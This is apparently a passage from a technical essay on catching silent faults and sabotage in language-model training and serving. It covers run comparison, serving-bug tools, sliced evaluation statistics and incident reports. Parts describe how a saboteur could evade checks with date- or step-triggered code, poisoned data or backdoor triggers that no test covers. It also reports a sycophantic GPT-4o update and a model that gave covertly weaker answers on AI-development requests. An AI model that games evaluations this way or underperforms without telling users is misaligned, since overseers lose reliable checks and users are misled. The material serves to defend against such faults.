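Repeating a calculation on the same chip misses a defect that produces the same wrong answer both times. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by giving two groups of machines the same batch and comparing their results. They studied 23 defective GPUs and found that standard stress tests missed over 60 percent of such devices, because many faults appear only with particular data. Replaying the exact training work is more reliable, but some faults recur very rarely. The share of replays that reproduced the error ranged from 100 percent to one in 100 million.

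### Silent errors in serving software

Bugs in the software that runs a finished model can also damage its answers, as happened at Anthropic. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, and studied the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, in 44 percent of cases, was text that looked normal but scored worse on benchmarks. The serving engine, the code that defines each model, the kernels and rounding each caused between 19 and 31 percent of the errors.

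Google's Gemma 3 model lost nearly 30 percent of its accuracy on HellaSwag when it ran on vLLM, because the software limited attention to a sliding window in every layer instead of only some. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the bug.

The natural reference here is a slower, simpler program that runs the same model. Bitwise identity is too strict for this comparison, because two independently written programs round differently even when both are correct. EKKA, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, uses an AI agent to match the components of the two programs and then measures each component's error relative to normal rounding:

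error ratio = ‖*T* − *F*‖ / ‖*R* − *F*‖

*T* is the tested program's output, *R* is the reference program's output at the same low precision, *F* is the reference program's output at full precision, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a difference. A ratio near 1 means that *T* differs from *F* by about as much as rounding alone would cause. EKKA looks for the first component after which the ratio stays above 1.5. In tests, the 99th percentile of the ratios for healthy components was at most 1.41, while faulty components had ratios from 3.1 to 1,094.

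Given 17 known bugs, EKKA included the faulty component among its three suspects in 80 percent of first attempts, at about $30 a case. It also diagnosed four previously unexplained errors, and the developers confirmed all four diagnoses. These are good results for explaining a known problem, but weaker evidence that EKKA could find an unsuspected one, because it starts with a bug report and prompts that reproduce the error. Gu and colleagues also consider it a poor fit for timing bugs and hardware faults. It would miss a fault whose effect stays close to the size of a rounding error.

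### What an exact comparison can miss

Bitwise comparison works only if both runs are supposed to compute the same thing. A new attention design, like those in OlmPool, changes the numbers at the first operation it touches, and the mismatch doesn't show whether the model will be worse at long documents. An approved change can also hide a harmful one, because once one number differs, every later number may differ too. It is therefore safer to add changes one at a time and compare each version with the one before.

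If a bug gives the same wrong answer every time, the reference must also be free of that bug. Hugging Face's earlier trials for SmolLM3 did not meet this requirement because they shared its seed bug. The PyTorch race condition was easier to expose because its effects varied with timing, so a second run of the same code was enough. In 9 of the 20 ByteDance cases, the reference was such a rerun.

A fault that depends on a rare condition will show up only if the condition occurs during the comparison. If the condition occurs in one step in 3,000 on average, a 100-step comparison has about a 3 percent chance of including it, and a 9,000-step comparison has about a 95 percent chance. Replays on fewer machines can also miss a fault. Zhou and colleagues saw a hardware error in a run on 1,024 machines that disappeared in a replay on 512, because the replay did not include the faulty machine. A saboteur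 could evade the comparison with code that acts only after a certain date or step number. Test batches full of rare characters and very long documents would run more of the code, but the main way to find a date or step-number condition is to read the code.

Comparing the runs also does not detect poisoned data, because both runs process the poisoned documents in the same way. A fingerprint of the data files can reveal changes made after approval, but it cannot show that the approved files were clean.

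### When the comparison is worth its cost

Exact comparison is most useful for changes that should not affect the trained model, such as a faster kernel or a way of saving memory. If all the weights match after 100 steps, the two versions have produced the same model, and any skill test would give both the same score, apart from randomness in the test. The comparison therefore covers every language and skill, including those nobody thought to test, but it doesn't show whether the versions would still match after more steps or on different training text.

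The checker still needs sliced loss and skill tests for the rest of the run, because they can reveal damage from a condition that didn't occur during the short comparison. They are also the main checks on changes meant to alter the model, such as a new data filter or learning rate. An outside buyer who has only the finished weights can't repeat the training and has to rely on tests of the model.

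## How much an evaluation suite has to cover

In 2025 and again in 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models noticed damage that the company's extensive tests had not flagged. The 2025 bugs were in the systems that serve the models, and the 2026 changes were in Claude Code, a programming tool built on them, so neither case was a pretraining fault. Both cases are still useful for planning a test suite, because a training fault can also affect only a small share of requests, or only requests made in unusual conditions.

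### The serving bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time but affected different requests.

| Bug | Requests affected | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% at the worst point | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms |
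| Output corruption | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and probably to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Late August to 12 September |

The routing error affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server.

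The routing error in early August would barely have changed the score on a general test. If 0.8 percent of the test questions had gone to the wrong servers, and accuracy on those questions had fallen by 10 points, the overall score would have fallen by 0.08 points. Even at the peak, with 16 percent of questions misrouted, it would have fallen by only 1.6 points. A test run on separate servers would have shown no change.

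Anthropic's report said its evaluations missed the damage partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug for months, until engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause.

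Users' reports led Anthropic to the bugs. In *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for details that helped isolate the bugs. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, but engineers did not connect the two at first.

Anthropic then wrote evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and began running evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment and replaced the approximate calculation behind the compiler bug with an exact one. According to InfoQ, the programmer Mike Hearn saw no sign of unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations. He has a point about the compiler bug, because a direct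 test of the faulty operation could have been far more sensitive than any score on finished answers.

### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later wave of complaints to three product changes. The models' weights had not changed, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium to shorten long waits. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed, so its mistake was misjudging the size of the harm. It restored the high setting on 7 April after complaints.

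On 26 March, an update to Claude Code introduced a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole program. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from most staff who tried to reproduce it, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

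On 16 April, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final answer. Engineers then investigated complaints with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

On a test that measures the damaged ability, about 690 questions are enough to detect a 3-point drop at a flip rate of 10 percent. But if only one of 20 equally weighted evaluations falls by 3 points, their average falls by 0.15 points, and a suite without that evaluation does not show the drop, however many questions it has.

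Users again noticed the problem first. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become more likely to change code without reading it first. Such a change can appear in records of how a model works before it affects the share of tasks the model completes.

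Anthropic now runs a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and measures the effect of each line separately. More of its staff use the public version, and it gradually releases changes that might reduce quality. Anthropic also tested its automatic code reviewer on the change that had caused the idle-session bug. When given the surrounding code, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This test covered only one known bug, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer would find unknown ones.

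### How many questions 500 slices need

Suppose a team wants to notice a 10-point drop in accuracy on any of 500 slices. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent, it has to test each slice at an error rate of 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001. The alarm threshold then rises from 1.645 standard errors to 3.719. For 80 percent power and a flip rate of 20 percent, the power formula for paired tests gives

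*N* = (3.719 + 0.842)² × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 416

questions per slice, or 208,000 in all. On a slice with a true 10-point drop, the new model would lose about 62 answers that the old one got right and gain about 21. The alarm goes off when losses exceed gains by 34 or more.

The total grows quickly as the drop gets smaller, because halving the drop quadruples the number of questions.

| True drop on one slice | Questions per slice, flip rate 20% | Total for 500 slices | Total at a flip rate of 10% |
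|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 416 | 208,000 | 104,000 |
| 5 points | 1,664 | 832,000 | 416,000 |
| 3 points | 4,622 | 2.3 million | 1.2 million |
| 1 point | 41,600 | 20.8 million | 10.4 million |

For short questions, writing the suite is much harder than running it. At five minutes each, 208,000 questions would take one person about ten years to write. At 500 tokens per answer, one model would generate 104 million tokens to answer them all. That takes about as much arithmetic as one training step in the K2 Team's largest run, though chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

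Testing in two rounds reduces the number of answers needed from each model from 208,000 to about 95,000. The team first gives each slice 172 questions and uses the loose 5 percent threshold, which flags one healthy slice in 20. It then retests the flagged slices, about 25 if all are healthy, with 347 new questions each and a false-alarm rate of 0.002. A healthy slice still has a 0.0001 chance of failing both rounds, and a 10-point drop still has about an 80 percent chance of being caught. But the team cannot know in advance which slices it will retest, so it will have fewer questions to write only if it can produce new ones on demand.

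### Combinations

Damage can be confined to one combination of domain, language and task, such as legal questions in Tamil that require a summary of a long document. A suite with a separate slice for every combination soon becomes too large to write. In the next table, the 10-point drop and the 20 percent flip rate stay the same, and the allowed error rate falls as the number of slices grows.

| Slices defined by | Number of slices | Questions per slice | Total |
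|---|---|---|---|
| 20 languages | 20 | 266 | 5,300 |
| Language × 25 domains | 500 | 416 | 208,000 |
| Language × domain × 10 skills | 5,000 | 522 | 2.6 million |
| Language × domain × skill × 4 input lengths | 20,000 | 585 | 11.7 million |

Software testers deal with the same problem through pairwise testing. They choose a small set of combinations in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. Take two languages, two input lengths, and the presence or absence of a system message. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

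| Test | Language | Input | System message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Short | No |
| 2 | English | Long | Yes |
| 3 | Tamil | Short | Yes |
| 4 | Tamil | Long | No |

If the model fails on long Tamil inputs, test 4 detects the fault. But if it fails only when a long Tamil input follows a system message, it passes all four tests, because that fault depends on a combination of three values.

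The savings are larger for the 20,000 combinations in the earlier table. Covering every pair of language and domain takes at least 500 combinations, and 500 are enough to cover all the other pairs as well. A team that already plans 500 language-and-domain slices can therefore assign a skill and an input length to each one and cover every pair with the same 208,000 questions. Those 500 combinations include only 10 percent of the 5,000 combinations of language, domain and skill, so the suite has a 90 percent chance of missing a fault confined to a single one of the 5,000. Each language-and-domain pair would also be tested on only one skill and at one input length, so the team should change the assignments from one round to the next.

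Changes to a model can combine in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. Several adjustments in this update had looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

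Ten changes that can each be on or off combine in 1,024 ways, but six combinations are enough to include every pair of changes in all four on/off settings. A team may be able to do six small training runs when it can't do 1,024, though differences between seeds could hide a modest effect. The team would also have to test the final combination, which may not be among the six.

### What a clean result proves

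A model that passes all *n* independent tests may still have a true failure rate *q* above zero. The probability of passing them all is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is close to *e* raised to −*nq* when *q* is small. This probability falls to 5 percent when *nq* is about 3, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that finding no events does not show that a drug is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether the grader would have recognised a failure. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

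Suppose the team checks 208,000 answers and none recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The rate of such answers is then probably below 1 in 69,000. A service with 100 million similar requests a day could still give about 1,400 dangerous answers daily.

The bound applies only to requests drawn the same way as the test questions. If the team samples 208,000 requests at random from real use, a slice that makes up 0.05 percent of the traffic contributes about 104 of them, and finding no failures only bounds that slice's failure rate at about 3 percent. A slice that makes up one request in 100,000 contributes about two. It has a 12 percent chance of contributing none, in which case the model could fail on every request in the slice without the test detecting it.

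The rule of three also works for subgroups if the tester counts only the cases in the subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. A slice with 416 clean answers therefore has a failure rate below about 0.7 percent. To make this claim about all 500 slices at once, the team needs higher confidence for each. The rule of three is fixed at 95 percent confidence, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula for this purpose. With a 0.0001 chance of error per slice, the 3 becomes ln 10,000, or 9.2, and the upper bound on each slice's failure rate rises to 2.2 percent.

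The tests also have to be independent. If a program made the 416 questions by changing the names and numbers in 40 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 40 independent tests, for which the bound is 7.5 percent. A clean result is also not evidence against a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the questions.

### Estimating what the suite leaves out

A team can use Good-Turing estimation to estimate how much of its users' activity falls outside the kinds of request it knows about. The team sorts a random sample of requests into kinds and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. That count divided by the sample size estimates the chance that the next request will be of a kind not in the sample.

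Suppose a sample of 1,000 requests falls into 180 kinds, 60 of which occur only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 6 percent (60 / 1,000) of future requests will be of kinds missing from the sample. A kind seen only once could easily have been missed, so when there are many such kinds, many others are probably missing from the sample. A suite covering all 180 kinds would therefore cover about 94 percent of use.

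The estimate gives the share of requests that belong to missing kinds, but not the number of those kinds. An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough lower limit for that number. It squares the count of kinds seen once and divides by twice the count of kinds seen twice. If 60 kinds occurred once and 30 occurred twice, at least about 60² / (2 × 30) = 60 kinds are missing.

Both results depend on how finely the team sorts the requests. If the team counts requests about each medicine as a separate kind, far more kinds will occur only once, and the estimated gap will grow. The results also describe only ordinary use during the sampling period. Neither accounts for new uses that appear later, or for the fact that missing a kind of medical emergency matters more than missing a kind of joke.

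The same method works for faults. If a team sorts 50 confirmed user complaints into 12 causes and five of those causes appear only once, about one in ten of the next complaints will probably have a cause the team hasn't seen. However, complaints are not a random sample of faults, because users rarely report damage they can't recognise.

### Choosing the slices

It is better to give every chosen slice the minimum number of questions first, then divide any that remain in proportion to use. Dividing all the questions by use would leave small slices with too few. For example, a language with 0.05 percent of requests would get 104 of 208,000 questions, but it needs 416.

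The suite should include rarely used slices where mistakes could cause harm. Children's drug doses and checks on who may log in both belong in it, even if they make up one request in 100,000. Harmful behaviours such as sycophancy also need their own slices. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI's checks produced hundreds of signals before the company released a sycophantic update, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block releases over such behaviour, even on expert judgement alone.

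When time is short, it is best to choose tests based on what the change could plausibly affect. A new data filter needs tests on the languages and subjects that lose the most pages, which the team can find by running the filter on labelled text. A change to attention needs tests on long documents. A faster kernel for the embedding table needs tests on rare tokens, and a new way of storing conversations needs tests on sessions that have been idle for an hour or a day. The person who wrote the change can suggest where it might do harm, but someone else should suggest other places, because bugs often affect things that person didn't consider.

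This last guide is also the easiest to get wrong. For example, few people would have expected a limit on message length to reduce code quality. Each round should therefore include some slices with no apparent connection to the change.

### Tools that map abilities and write tests

Language models can now do part of this work. *EvalTree* (2025) sorts the questions in an existing benchmark into a tree of abilities, from broad to narrow, and finds the branches where a model does badly. A checker looking for damage could instead count the flips on each branch. As with clusters of documents, the worst branch needs a second test on new questions.

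A map of an existing benchmark cannot include abilities the benchmark leaves out. *Automated Capability Discovery* (2025) has one model invent tasks for another model, or for itself, and groups the results into strengths and weaknesses. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in 2025, tests behaviour in longer exchanges. One model plays the users and simulates software tools, and another scores the conversations for problems such as deception and sycophancy.

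These tools make the 208,000 questions much cheaper to produce, and they can supply the new questions that two-round testing requires. But a model that knows little Yoruba will write poor questions in Yoruba, so the tests may be weakest in the languages where they are most needed. A model suspected of damage shouldn't write or grade its own tests, since it may be unable to produce the questions that would expose the damage. Speakers of each language should check a sample of the questions.

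A paired comparison still works when some questions are faulty. If 10 percent of the answer keys are wrong and both models fail those questions, a true 10-point drop is measured as a 9-point drop. The flip rate also falls by a tenth, so detecting the drop takes only about 11 percent more questions.

### When the damage is deliberate

In June 2026, a newly released Anthropic model had a narrow weakness that the company had introduced on purpose. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave weaker answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It had disclosed the policy in the model's 319-page system card, so this was not secret sabotage by an insider. After strong criticism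 from researchers, it agreed to make the restriction visible. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that invisible safeguards can be aimed more narrowly because users can probe visible ones.

Someone relying on general tests would probably not have found the restriction. A random sample of 208,000 real requests would contain only about 62 of the affected kind, too few to detect a 10-point drop even at the loose 5 percent threshold. In the same article, Goldman cites a business professor who found the model considerably better than almost every other public model, which is consistent with a restriction that affects so few requests. An outside tester who already suspected that AI development tasks were affected could have compared the new model with its predecessor on a few hundred of them. Anthropic reported gains of 10 to 20 points elsewhere, so a much smaller gain on these tasks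 would have been suspicious.

A saboteur who has read the evaluation suite can choose a target it doesn't cover, so the suite's size hardly matters if it omits one useful slice.

Random selection removes this advantage. If a team tests ten of 100 slices in each round, and draws them only after the model's weights are final for that round, any damaged slice has a 10 percent chance of being tested, whether the damage is accidental or deliberate. Over 20 rounds, the chance rises to 88 percent. If the team tested the same ten slices every time, the chance would stay at 10 percent for accidental damage and zero for sabotage. Random selection doesn't help with a trigger, however, unless someone writes tests that include it.

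### Private and rotating tests

The choice of slices in an evaluation suite needs as much protection as the questions. Keeping the questions private stops someone from training the model on the answers, which would keep test scores high while the underlying ability declined. But a saboteur who wants to damage the model's Tamil only needs to know whether the suite tests Tamil.

Outsiders can't check private test questions for errors or confirm that a developer ran the tests fairly. The tests also become less private with use, because each run exposes the questions to the people and systems that handle it, and detailed results show a saboteur which damage went unnoticed. The people who hold the tests can limit this by telling the training team only whether the model passed overall, until a fault needs investigating. No one who can change the training code should hold the tests.

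Rotating the questions limits the damage from a leak but makes scores hard to compare over time, because a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. Running the reference model on each new set solves this problem but requires a second run. Rotation also helps detect accidental faults, because a changing suite covers more slices over a year than a fixed one of the same size.

A sensible compromise is a stable public suite for comparison over time and a smaller private one for detecting sabotage. The private suite may not be worth the trouble for a team whose members all have good reason to trust each other. It is much more useful when many people, or AI agents, can change the training code and read the test list.

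### A schedule of checks

The checks that are most exact and need the least compute should come first. Comparing two versions of the code for 100 steps can expose a bug before it affects the main run, whereas Hugging Face found its seed bug only after training on a trillion tokens and had to start again. Sliced loss can be measured at every checkpoint because it needs no graders. The full set of skill tests can wait until the end of each training stage, when the model is good enough at the tasks for a decline to show.

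The sizes in the schedule follow from the examples above and would change with a team's own slices, flip rates and tolerance for harm.

| When | Which checks to run | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Code change that should leave the model the same | Have someone other than the author read the code. Compare old and new versions bit by bit, and include batches with rare characters and very long documents. | 2 steps for every change, 100 before it enters the main run |
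| Code or data change meant to alter the model | Compare bit by bit with the change switched off. Then train small models with and without it, and compare sliced loss and the skills it could touch. For a data filter, examine the discarded pages by slice. For a change to attention, run a trial long-context extension. | One or more small runs of each version, depending on the variation between seeds |
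| Each checkpoint | Compare loss on every slice with the reference run. Measure bits per byte on correct answers. Once the model does well above chance, add paired skill tests on ten randomly drawn slices. | 55 million tokens of text; about 4,000 questions |
| End of each training stage | Run paired tests on all slices, including long documents. Try the list of suspected triggers and run a trigger scanner. | 208,000 questions, or about 95,000 answers from each model in two rounds |
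| Release | Repeat the paired tests on the exact software, hardware and standing instructions that users will get. Add private slices drawn after the weights are final. Let expert testers block the release. | The full suite, plus the private one |
| After release | Start with a small share of users. Test the live servers continuously, and match user complaints against a dated list of changes. | A small random set of slices every day |

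The team needs to rerun the release checks after any later change to the serving software or the standing instructions. If running the full suite each time is too expensive, the team can test the slices that the change could affect and a random sample of the others. Even short edits need this testing, since a two-sentence instruction limiting output length reduced Claude Code's quality.
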